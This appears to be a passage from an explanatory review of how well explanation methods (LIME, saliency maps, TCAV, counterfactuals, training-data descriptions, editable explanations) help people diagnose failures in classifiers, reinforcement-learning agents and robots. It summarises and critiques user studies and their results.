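A more recent experiment fits this account. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) trained agents to make coffee in a simple game world. The recipe used odd ingredients such as lava so that people couldn't guess it from common sense. The researchers then moved, blocked or removed an object, and the agent failed. A model trained alongside the agent worked backwards from the action the agent should have taken and generated a scene that would have led the agent to choose it.

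Seventy people watched the failures and saw four snapshots of each. One group also saw the generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants then described the cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases for what had happened to it, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

| What had changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| An unnecessary object was missing | 27% | 3% |
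| A necessary object had moved | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked a necessary object | 62% | 27% |
| A necessary object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

These pictures were about the agent, like the ones in Space Invaders. People could see them while answering and could compare what the agent expected with what was there.

Singh and colleagues treat the altered object as the cause, but a developer could reasonably blame the training. The researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed, and a better-trained agent would have coped with a stove in a new place. Each failure therefore came from both the training and the changed surroundings. Because the researchers asked what someone had tampered with, participants couldn't answer that the training was at fault. An operator will find it more useful to know about the stove, because she can move it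 back. But unless she also learns that the agent can't cope with change, she will have the same trouble the next time someone rearranges the kitchen.

Explanations of a single action seem to be poor at revealing what an agent is trying to achieve. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pacman agent was pursuing, including the odd one of losing a life as fast as possible. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time:

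| Explanation | Correct |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of its next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map, marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. People apparently assumed that the agent used the marked objects the way they would have. The expected rewards helped mainly with the agent that was trying to die, because its rewards were the only negative ones. People were often overconfident, and how well they felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

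### No replication so far

No one appears to have directly replicated the Space Invaders experiment, and its main result comes from 30 people, one game and one flaw. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have applied counterfactual explanations of such agents only in simplified settings like grid worlds and Atari games.

Studies that let people question or repair an agent have been small, and their participants often knew more about computing than an ordinary user. In *ASQ-IT* (2023), 13 people who had all taken a course in AI or machine learning tested a tool for querying an agent's behaviour. In *Interactive Explanations* (2021), 13 people without expertise in reinforcement learning repaired a Super Mario bot that got stuck at three points, but eight of the 13 had a background in computer science.

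In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark for comparing explanation methods on the same controlled set of malfunctions, having found no study that does this. An AI coding agent would use an explanation tool to try to repair a broken agent, and its score would depend on how well the repaired agent performs. The planned faults in a data-centre cooling system include a thermometer that reads 5°C too high and an agent that trained on summer weather but has to work in winter.

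Those two faults would also be a good test for people. Both could make the cooling system perform badly, but one needs a new thermometer and the other needs new training. The proposed benchmark won't show whether an operator could tell which fault was present, because the coding agent can inspect the code and retrain the system without having to name the cause.

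## Image classifiers that learned from misleading data

Researchers deliberately introduced a flaw in the Space Invaders agent by hiding its ship, but an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, can pick up a flaw from its training pictures without anyone intending it. If all the wolves in the training pictures stand in snow, the classifier may learn to label any picture with snow "wolf", even if the animal is a husky. The link between snow and wolves is then a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but is not the real reason for it.

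Training adjusts a classifier until it makes few mistakes on labelled pictures, regardless of how it avoids them. If only one of two animals is usually photographed in snow, the classifier may never learn to tell them apart by the shape of the muzzle, because a white lower half of the picture is easier to detect. Testing often misses the problem because the test pictures usually come from the same collection and contain the same snow. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that average accuracy therefore makes a classifier look better than it is, and mentions one that recognized horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture.

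The same thing happens with text. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The word "Posting", part of the message header, appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The classifier scored 94.0 per cent on test messages from the same collection, but only 57.3 per cent on web pages about the two subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its score fell to 88.6 per cent on the messages but rose to 69.0 per cent on the web pages. Someone who compared the two versions only on the test messages would have chosen the original, even though it was worse at classifying the web pages.

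### How LIME and saliency maps work

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME, a method that explains a single answer from any classifier. For a picture, it works like this:

1. The software divides the picture into patches of similar pixels.
2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf".
4. It fits a simple formula that predicts this probability by adding up a weight for each visible patch. Copies that are closer to the original count for more.
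5. It shows the patches with the largest positive weights.

Here is an invented example with only two patches:

| Snow | Head | Probability of "wolf" |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Visible | 0.90 |
| Visible | Grey | 0.85 |
| Grey | Visible | 0.20 |
| Grey | Grey | 0.15 |

The formula that fits these numbers is 0.15 + 0.70 × snow + 0.05 × head, where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if not. Snow has 14 times the weight of the head, so LIME would highlight the snow.

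The formula holds only for this picture and small changes to it. It can also attribute the classifier's output only to patches of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that label, because the sepia colour covers the whole photograph.

LIME's explanations also depend on how it hides a patch. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that filling a snowy patch with its average colour leaves an off-white patch that still looks like snow, so the classifier's answer may barely change even if it depends on snow. *LIMEtree* therefore questions what the well-known husky picture reveals about snow, but its own example used a general classifier with categories such as "chihuahua", not the one Ribeiro and colleagues had trained to rely on snow.

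The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score for "wolf" changes when one pixel changes slightly. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.02, that pixel's gradient is 2. The software computes the gradient for every pixel and colours the pixels with the largest values.

The effect of a small change can be a poor guide to what the classifier relies on. If the classifier is already certain because of the snow, slightly brighter snow may make no difference, and Ribeiro and colleagues note that gradients are near zero for confident predictions. Two common variants try to improve on this. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over many copies of the picture, each with random noise added. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients as a blank picture, usually black, gradually turns into the real one, then multiplies each pixel's total by its difference from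 the blank. If the blank is black, a black pixel always gets a value of zero, however important it is.

LIME and saliency maps show which parts of an image influenced a classifier, but the viewer has to work out which feature of those parts mattered. A highlighted patch of snow could mean that the classifier responds to snow, to anything white, or to a lack of detail. The classifier in the husky experiment also predicted "wolf" for images with a light background but no snow.

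### The husky experiment

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 training pictures, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 other pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

They showed ten of its answers to 27 graduate students. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted it to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME explanations and answered again:

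| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

All the students had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Ribeiro and colleagues chose them because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations, so the result doesn't show that LIME would help a non-expert. Almost half the students had thought of snow without LIME, though they had other theories as well.

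The rise from 12 to 25 is too large to be luck. But no group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look. At least one student mentioned snow or the background but still trusted the classifier.

### Picture or caption?

Many saliency maps are harder to interpret than a highlighted patch of snow. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2018) tested whether people could tell from such maps if a classifier used a picture or the caption printed on it. The classifiers sorted pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. In one version of the training data, the caption always named the object, and in another, each caption was a random word. To find out what each classifier relied on, the researchers tested it on pictures without captions.

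Fifty people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw four pictures at a time with their saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 10 how important the picture and the caption were to the classifier. From the maps, they correctly identified which was more important only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

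People badly misjudged the two taxi classifiers, which both relied mainly on the picture. They thought the caption mattered more than the picture to the classifier trained with correct captions. They saw no difference in importance between the two for the classifier trained with random words, even though it had no reason to use the captions.

Saliency maps may highlight writing in a picture whether or not the classifier uses it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by adding a text tag to pictures of dogs. They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. SmoothGrad maps scored 0.76 on average for classifiers that relied on the tag and 0.73 for classifiers that didn't, so a highlighted tag on a dog picture is almost no evidence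 that the classifier relies on it. The maps were somewhat more informative for X-rays of hands, with scores of 0.66 and 0.53.

### Dog classifiers with planted defects

An earlier experiment tested whether people would use saliency maps to reject a bad classifier. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers. The researchers recruited them through a university mailing list, and more than 80 per cent had experience with machine learning. For each classifier, participants saw pictures of dogs, each with the predicted breed and a saliency map. They rated how ready the classifier was for sale from 1 to 5 and gave a reason.

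One classifier was normal. The researchers had trained another on random breed names, erased what a third had learned in its last layer, and tested a normal one on breeds it had never learned. People rejected all three defective cases mainly because the breed names were wrong, so they hardly needed the maps.

The remaining defect was a spurious correlation. The researchers had pasted the dogs onto backgrounds that depended on the breed, so every Chihuahua stood against a blue sky and every Great Pyrenees in snow. Participants saw pictures with the same backgrounds, so most of the predicted breeds were probably right and only the maps could give the defect away. These are the average ratings:

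| Type of map | Normal classifier | Classifier that relied on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people relied mainly on the predicted breeds and not on the maps. That is true of the defects that produced wrong breeds, but for the spurious correlation, most people said that the map had not highlighted the part of the picture they expected. With two of the three types of map, they also rated this classifier much lower than the normal one. They noticed a problem but were not sure enough to reject the classifier outright.

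With integrated gradients, people rated the flawed classifier slightly higher than the normal one, so a map can also hide the problem. The experiment can't show how much the maps helped because everyone saw one, and a picture of a dog pasted onto a motorway may look suspicious even without a map.

### A flaw nobody has mentioned

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues tested conditions closer to those of a real failure, in which nobody knows what to look for. They asked 200 people to rate dog classifiers in the same way, but warned only some of them about possible spurious correlations. About half the participants had trained a machine learning model, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The published ratings combine all the participants, so they don't show how non-experts did.

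Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw the results of TCAV, a method by Kim and colleagues that tests whether a classifier relies on a particular concept. To test for snow, a developer collects pictures of snow and some random pictures, and the software finds how the network's internal activity differs between the two groups. It then computes the share of wolf pictures for which shifting that activity slightly towards "snow" would raise the "wolf" score. If the share is far more than half, the classifier probably relies on snow.

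A third group saw the training pictures that had most influenced the classifier's answer, and a fourth got no explanation. The table shows the median ratings, where 5 means that the person would definitely recommend the classifier:

| | Normal, no warning | Flawed, no warning | Normal, warned | Flawed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
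| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been warned and saw TCAV results rejected the flawed classifier. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works if people don't know what to look for. This is slightly too harsh, because people who got no warning still gave the flawed classifier a lower rating if they saw a SmoothGrad map or TCAV results (3) than if they saw no explanation (4). But 3 is the middle of the scale and wouldn't stop anyone from using the classifier. Seeing the influential training pictures didn't help people tell the two classifiers apart.

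The researchers trained classifiers to rely on a blurred background, and all the saliency methods struggled to reveal this flaw, as they did with the sepia photographs. A saliency map can mark the background, but a viewer would have to guess that the blur was the problem.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanation methods may detect unknown spurious correlations, but it did not test people. Scores of this kind compare a flawed classifier's explanations with a normal one's, which a person judging a single classifier can't do.

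### What an operator can't do

These methods suit a developer who can form a hypothesis about the data, test it on more examples and retrain the classifier. In an example that Adebayo and colleagues use, a classifier detects arthritis in knee X-rays by looking for a hospital's tag. A developer who suspects the tag can examine saliency maps for X-rays that have it, or collect a set of tags for TCAV. She can also add the tag to X-rays without it and count how often the answer changes to "arthritis". If it usually does, she can remove the tags from the training data and retrain the classifier.

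A radiographer who uses the classifier can do much less:

| Step | Developer | Radiographer |
|---|---|---|
| Form a hypothesis | Can search the training data for patterns | Can't see the training data, but knows the hospital and its equipment |
| Test it | Can run any method on thousands of labelled X-rays | Can try a few altered X-rays, if the system accepts them |
| Retrain | Yes | No |

The radiographer may be better at guessing what the classifier relies on, because she knows that patients with severe arthritis usually go to one particular clinic, and that this clinic puts its own tag on X-rays. She can then cover the tag and run the classifier again. If the answer changes, she has good evidence that the classifier relies on the tag, and she can cover it from now on. If the classifier instead relies on the type of scanner, as one trained to detect hip fractures did, she can only stop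 trusting it and tell the developer.

Developers also find it hard to write explanations that non-experts could use. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, developers wrote explanations for the users of a medical AI system. The researchers judged 88 per cent of the solutions likely to be incomprehensible to people without expertise in machine learning, though they did not test this with users. Many of the solutions used terms such as "confusion matrix", a table of a classifier's right and wrong answers.

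Non-experts can do one of the developer's steps well if someone else does the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to improve the classifier that had learned the word "Posting". In each round, participants saw ten messages with the ten most important words in each, and marked those the classifier shouldn't use. The researchers deleted the marked words, retrained the classifier and passed the result to new participants. Accuracy on the web pages rose over three rounds, although participants knew nothing about these pages and spent only 3.6 minutes each on average.

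These people needed no knowledge of machine learning because LIME showed them words, and anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with atheism, whereas a highlighted patch of an X-ray is harder to judge. They also didn't have to explain a particular mistake or decide whether training was to blame, because the researchers had already settled that.

### What newer studies have tested

Human studies from 2025 and 2026 have neither confirmed nor overturned the result about unknown spurious correlations, because they addressed easier or different questions. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants marked features that a classifier shouldn't use, and the software then removed those features. But the participants had already read about wolves and snow in the instructions, so they were like the people whom Adebayo and colleagues warned.

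Other studies test whether people can read an explanation. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) recruited 200 people from 21 countries, showed each of them 31 heat maps and asked which object the model was focusing on. This is a useful check on the maps, but someone who correctly answers "the snow" hasn't necessarily realized that snow is a bad way to recognize wolves. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) cites research in which even data scientists drew wrong conclusions from explanations that were easy to understand.

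*DEXTER* (2025) describes in words what a classifier relies on, which addresses one weakness of saliency maps. For a classifier that recognized dog sleds, none of the five most important features included a sled. A non-expert could understand that finding immediately. But the 100 people in the user study judged how well generated pictures matched what the classifier attended to, so the study doesn't show whether the descriptions help anyone explain a failure.

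A bad explanation may be worse than none. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers, and uninformative explanations made them worse at it. This matters for saliency maps that highlight a tag whether or not the classifier uses it, because they look as convincing as informative ones.

### Describing the training data

A developer can tell users about the data behind a system instead of explaining an answer. In *Data-Centric Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2021) designed a screen of questions and answers about how people collected and labelled the data, whom the data represent and what problems the data have. For example, users can read that a person labelled each facial expression from the photograph and its context.

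They tested it with 27 people, 10 of whom had no background in computing, engineering or machine learning. Each person read about four imaginary systems. Two of them, one that recommended bail decisions and one that recognized facial expressions, had data with obvious problems, such as small samples and too few people from some groups. The other two, which assessed university applicants and identified speakers by voice, had fairly balanced data.

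Participants trusted the systems with balanced data more (a median of 31 versus 26.5 on a scale from 6 to 42) and considered them fairer. Experts and beginners did not differ significantly. Four of the nine experts worried that the descriptions would be more useful to people with expertise, but almost all participants found them easy to understand.

The comparison is flawed because the problems always appeared in the same two systems, and people may distrust software that recommends bail decisions whatever its data look like. The comparison also had no group without descriptions. Five participants said they trusted the systems more simply because the developers had provided an explanation, which would be a mistake if the data were bad.

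The study tested whether people could judge a system in general, not whether they could trace a particular failure, since no participant saw a system make a mistake. In an interview, one expert came close to tracing a failure by imagining being rejected by a university and then finding that only 1 per cent of the applicants in the data were from India. That would be a good reason to suspect the data, but low grades might still have caused the rejection.

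Maria would have the same difficulty. Suppose she reads in the manual that the robot's training pictures included no double-walled glass. She should then consider a training flaw more likely when the robot misses such a cup. But the manual is the same when there is jam on the lens, so she can't learn from it what went wrong today. In terms of Bayes' rule, it changes the odds she starts with but adds no evidence about this failure. She still has to send the robot for the keys to find out whether it can see anything.

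Later studies have asked people to find problems themselves. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), Anik and Bunt had 39 people criticize an automated hiring system after reading about its data, either as a continuous story or as questions and answers. The format affected how accurate their criticisms were. According to a summary of the project, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), people given the questions and answers made more precise criticisms but looked up only what they already suspected, while people who read the story connected more of the problems. This resembles the result with unknown spurious correlations, and suggests that explanations people have to search are poor at revealing flaws they haven't thought of.

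*Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) compared detailed descriptions of training data with summaries in a study of 32 people. The detailed descriptions took more mental effort, but participants preferred them and felt they understood the system better. They also trusted the system more, which is desirable only if the data are sound.

To trace a failure, an operator would need to know which training examples led to it. Lists of influential training pictures are meant to show this, but they didn't help people tell a flawed dog classifier from a normal one. Developers may find them more useful. *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2024) interviewed six developers and tested an interactive tool with 31 people to find out how such methods could fit into debugging. None of the ten practitioners interviewed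 for *Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* used these methods, which were not well known. Users were open to explanations based on training data but did not necessarily prioritize them.

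## Systems taught by their own users

The people who judged the dog classifiers had no part in choosing the training pictures. Many other systems learn partly from their users, who sort messages into folders, guide a robot's arm through a task or tell a system what a word means. When such a system fails, the user may have taught it the wrong thing. If Maria drags an email into the wrong folder, she makes an instruction fault, which becomes a training flaw as soon as the software learns from it. She can correct it without a developer by moving the message herself.

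*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes EluciDebug, a message sorter that shows users why it chose a folder and lets them edit the reasons. Each word that influenced the choice appears in the colour of the folder it favours, and more influential words appear larger. A bar chart shows all the words the sorter uses. Users can add or remove words, drag a bar up or down to change a word's weight, and undo any of these changes.

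### One message in the wrong folder

EluciDebug uses naive Bayes, a method that treats each word as independent evidence, much as the scout robot treated its sensors. For each folder, it takes the folder's share of all sorted messages and multiplies it by the probability of every word in the new message. The folder with the largest result wins. The probability of a word in a folder is:

(times the word appears in the folder + 1) / (all counted words in the folder + number of different words)

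Without the added 1, a word that had never appeared in a folder would reduce the whole product to zero.

In an invented example with three words, Maria has four messages in her Hockey folder and four in her Baseball folder. One message in the Baseball folder is there by mistake. It is about the Stanley Cup, a hockey trophy, and contains "Stanley" five times but neither of the other two words.

| Word | Count in Hockey | Probability in Hockey | Count in Baseball | Probability in Baseball |
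|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley | 1 | 2/10 = 0.2 | 5 | 6/10 = 0.6 |
| puck | 6 | 7/10 = 0.7 | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 |
| inning | 0 | 1/10 = 0.1 | 2 | 3/10 = 0.3 |

A new message about hockey contains "Stanley" twice and "puck" once. The folders are the same size, so only the words matter:

Hockey = 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.028

Baseball = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.036

The sorter puts the message in Baseball with 56 per cent confidence. Maria can find her mistake from the explanation, but not from that figure. She sees "Stanley" in the colour for baseball, slightly larger than "puck" in the colour for hockey. She knows that the Stanley Cup has nothing to do with baseball, so she looks up which messages contain "Stanley" and finds the one in the wrong folder. After she moves it, Hockey holds five of the eight messages, and the sorter puts the new message there with 95 per cent confidence.

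The explanation helps only because Maria has knowledge that the software lacks. If her favourite pitcher were called Stanley, the same display would be no cause for concern.

She could also have left the old message where it was and dragged up the hockey bar for "Stanley". EluciDebug would then replace the added 1 in the formula with a larger number. If that number is 8, the new message goes into Hockey with 76 per cent confidence. But the old message is still misfiled in Baseball, and its five mentions of "Stanley" still count as evidence for that folder. Users who can edit an explanation can fix a wrong answer without finding its cause, so a better sorter doesn't prove that its user diagnosed the error correctly.

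### Half an hour with the message sorter

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full version, while the other 37 saw no explanations and could only label messages. The sorter started with five messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unsorted ones, and people had 30 minutes to make its predictions as accurate as possible.

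| | With explanations | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Improvement in the sorter's F1 score per action | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Final F1 score | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1 score if the sorter used every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Understanding, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

People with explanations improved the sorter about twice as much with each action as people who only labelled messages. Their sorters were also better after the half hour, but only when the label-only group's sorters were limited to a small set of words chosen by the software. When Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the label-only group had better sorters, because they had labelled almost four times as many messages. The editing tools may have discouraged labelling, since three people who had the tools labelled no messages.

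To measure understanding, the researchers showed people three short training messages about swimming and tennis, asked how a sorter would classify 12 new ones and why, and scored only the reasons. People who had used the explanations did better, mostly on words that have no obvious link to a sport but happened to appear in the training messages. They scored 6.8 out of 8 on those words, compared with 2.8 for the others.

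However, only the people who had used the explanations got a chart of important words during this test, and they could have read many of the answers from it. Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size (1.8 and 0.6 out of 8), although the explanations had shown this effect throughout the half hour. The result is better evidence that non-experts can read such a chart than that they learned how the sorter works.

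Kulesza and colleagues did not report how often people mislabelled a message or whether the explanations helped them notice. The researchers supplied the ten starting labels, and the understanding test used prepared messages. The experiment therefore shows that users can correct a sorter efficiently, but it does not show that they can recognize their own mistakes in it.

### How much a user needs to know

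An earlier experiment tested whether knowing how a system works helps users correct it. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built AuPair, an internet radio service that learns from its listeners. Users could rate songs, tell it that a song was too mellow, or ask it to prefer certain kinds of artist.

All 62 participants learned how to use the controls. Thirty of them spent another 15 minutes learning how the software works, such as how it judges whether two artists are similar from the words people use to describe them. A user who knows this can see that a rare, specific word like "Merseybeat" steers the radio better than a common one like "oldies". Everyone then used AuPair at home for several days.

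The extra 15-minute lesson gave people a significantly better understanding of which settings would achieve a given goal, and they still had it on the fifth day. The others did not understand this significantly better after using the radio, but their confidence in their understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost matching that of the people who had the lesson. The hospital staff who worked with the patrol robot showed a similar pattern.

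Knowing more did not make people significantly happier with the music. Those whose understanding improved most over the five days found adjusting the radio more worth the effort, but their improved understanding accounted for only 7 per cent of the differences between people.

Some participants were disappointed because AuPair's library didn't have the music they wanted, whatever settings they chose. It held songs by about 5,300 artists, while a commercial service had over 80,000. A listener who keeps adjusting the controls to get a missing band has mistaken a gap in the library for a fault in their instructions. Teaching them how the software compares artists won't correct this mistake, but telling them that the band isn't in the library would.

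### Judging a failure you may have caused

Maria is an outside observer when a cereal box hides the cup, but if she taught the system herself, her teaching is a possible cause of the failure. Her advantage is that only she knows what she meant. If she wanted the blue cup but showed the robot the green one, no sensor reading can reveal the mistake. But the same knowledge can mislead her. She remembers meaning to file a message under Hockey, so she may not check whether she did. She also remembers the purpose of a demonstration, while the robot recorded only the movements.

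She also loses a useful comparison. With a factory-trained robot, she could check whether her neighbour's identical robot fails too. But Maria has taught only her own robot, so if the neighbour's works, the problem could be Maria's teaching or her robot's camera. To find out which, the neighbour would have to teach Maria's robot. If Maria wrongly blames the camera, she will clean it and then repeat the same bad lesson.

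Researchers often avoid this problem by assuming that one side is right. Moorman, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* that robots that learn from demonstrations are designed on the assumption that the person is the expert, while robots that coach people are designed on the opposite assumption. They propose a dialogue in which either side can lack information. If the person does something unexpected, the robot asks about it, and a language model decides whose knowledge to update. They planned to test this with people and a robot hosting a dinner party, but have not reported results.

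### Words that mean something else to the robot

An instruction can fail because the robot defines a word differently from the person who uses it. The 2019 study by Ramaraj and colleagues, in which 64 participants diagnosed 12 failures, was largely about this problem. The robot, Rosie, learns games and tasks from conversation. In one failure, an instructor tells Rosie that three locations in a line are captured, and Rosie replies that they are not. Rosie defines a captured location as one below a red block, which nobody could guess from the word.

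Participants had to choose the reason for each failure from a list. For some failures they had no help. For others they could question Rosie, for instance by asking what "captured" means, or see a display that marked the objects Rosie considered captured, or use both. These are the results for failures that involved a hidden definition or an unusual one, such as Rosie's idea of size:

| Help | Correct |
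|---|---|
| None | 28.9% |
| Display | 43.7% |
| Questions | 53.3% |
| Questions and display | 55.5% |

Asking Rosie questions made a significant difference with or without the display, but the display alone did not. This may be because the display shows which objects count as captured and leaves people to work out the rule, while Rosie's answer states the rule.

When the failure involved only familiar ideas such as colour, people were right 77.7 per cent of the time without help. They seem to have had little sense of when they needed help. On the hidden and unusual terms, their typical confidence without it was 4 out of 5, although they were wrong more than two thirds of the time. The statistical tests compare averages for the 12 failures, so different failures could give different results.

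People who find the mismatch can still disagree about who is at fault. The instructor's use of the word doesn't fit Rosie's definition, but that definition may not match what everyone else means by the word, and it may come from an earlier lesson. The instructor can rephrase the sentence or teach the word again. Teaching it again is better if she plans to use the word often.

In this study, a "mentor" in the scenario gave the instruction and the participants were bystanders, so none of them had to admit to a mistake of their own.

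### A vague order and a jammed gripper

*Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024) describes a Fetch robot that has to cope with both unclear instructions and broken hardware. The robot keeps records of how often each action succeeds in several situations: normal operation, a power failure, a gripper that can't hold anything, and a gripper that can hold only some objects. When an action that normally works fails, the robot compares its recent results with these records and assumes it is in the situation that fits best. It then chooses the plan most likely to succeed.

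When someone tells the robot to pick a gear, it can choose a small one, which it fetches successfully 83 per cent of the time, or a large one, at 77 per cent. It says "OK" and takes the small one. After the researchers jam the gripper so that it can't close fully, the robot responds to the same order by taking the large one.

Choosing the gear that is easier to grip is sensible if the user doesn't care which one she gets. But suppose she wanted the large gear and didn't think to say so. The two look alike, so when the robot brings the small one, she may well think it can't tell them apart. If it brings the large one the next day, she may think its vision has improved, when in fact its gripper has jammed and the large gear is now easier to grip. Because the robot doesn't tell her how it chose, she doesn't learn that the fault was in her instruction. To prevent this, it would only have to say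 that it chose the small gear because that one is easier to grip.

The human study did not test any of this. Twenty people recruited online watched videos of the robot with a jammed gripper, and the instruction was always a clear one, to pick up a container called the caddy. Thierauf and colleagues measured how willing people were to rely on the robot, from 1 to 7, and asked them to rank five versions of it for ease of operation, proactivity, interaction and understanding:

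| What the robot did | Trust |
|---|---|
| Failed and said nothing more | 2.33 |
| Failed and said that it could not pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| Failed and said that its gripper was jammed | 3.82 |
| Warned that it could not do it, then scooped up the caddy when told to | 4.01 |
| Warned that it could not do it and scooped up the caddy unasked | 4.53 |

People trusted each of the last three robots significantly more than either of the first two, but trust did not differ significantly among those three. The study can't show whether the explanation helped anyone find the cause, because participants had already watched a researcher fit the bracket that jammed the gripper. Participants also saw the silent robot first every time, which may have lowered its score.

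### What would have let the robot succeed

A counterfactual explanation can help a user decide what her request should have covered. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, imagine a robot much like Maria's. It learned to fetch ceramic and metal mugs in the factory, and it crashes when a user asks for her glass one. Their method has four steps:

1. The user demonstrates once what the robot should have done.
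2. The software edits the scene, for instance by changing the mug's material or colour, and checks how the robot would act in each version. It looks for the smallest number of edits that makes the robot's actions match the user's.
3. The user sees the failure beside the successful version and says whether the difference should matter.
4. If it shouldn't, the software copies the demonstration with every other value of that property and trains the robot on the copies.

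MIT EECS's *A faster way to teach a robot* illustrates the method with a mug's colour. If the robot would have picked up a mug of another colour and the user doesn't care about colour, one demonstration can teach it to pick up mugs of any colour. One of the simulations has 81 colours, so this saves a lot of work.

The third step distinguishes two causes that produce the same behavior. If the user wants any mug, the material should not have affected what the robot did, and the problem is a flaw in its training. But if she thinks of the glass object as a cup, the material is part of what she meant by "mug", and her request didn't specify it.

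Peng and colleagues began with a pilot study in which five people, given no explanation, tried to pick out the properties that mattered. None did better than chance. Two included too much because they weren't sure what would affect the robot. The other three left things out because they didn't imagine that the scene could be different. For example, they saw that the target was a pan and didn't consider that the robot might face another target next time.

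In the main experiment, 20 people judged failures in three simulations, two with an agent moving through a simple grid or room and one with a robot arm. About a quarter had a technical background, and a tenth had worked with machine learning. They first used the robot's behaviour to name the property they thought had caused each failure, then answered again after seeing the counterfactual. Their second answers were significantly more accurate in all three simulations. The gain was largest in the robot arm simulation, which had by far the most possible shapes and colours.

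Some of that gain may come from a second look, and some from reading the answer off the screen, since the counterfactual changes exactly the property that caused the failure. Asking people what should matter was a better test, because the picture doesn't show the answer. When the task specified the property, as in "go to the blue object", people correctly rejected the red alternative 79 per cent of the time.

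The remaining 21 per cent show how someone trying to repair a training flaw can introduce an instruction fault. If a person says that colour doesn't matter when it does, the software will train the robot on every colour, and the robot will then consistently bring the wrong object.

Here too, participants had no chance to blame themselves, because the researchers wrote the tasks and software supplied the demonstration that a real user would have to give.

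### Gaps in a demonstration

People can also teach a robot badly by leaving something out of a demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person showing a robot how to carry coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot learns to keep the cup upright but carries the coffee too close to the laptop.

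The demonstrations alone can't tell the robot whether she is indifferent to the laptop or forgot about it. In the mathematical model, each feature of the task affects her movements through a product:

how carefully she showed it × how much she cares about it

If the user paid no attention to the laptop, the first factor is zero, so the product is zero however much she cares. The robot therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations and asks about them, for example by telling her that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop.

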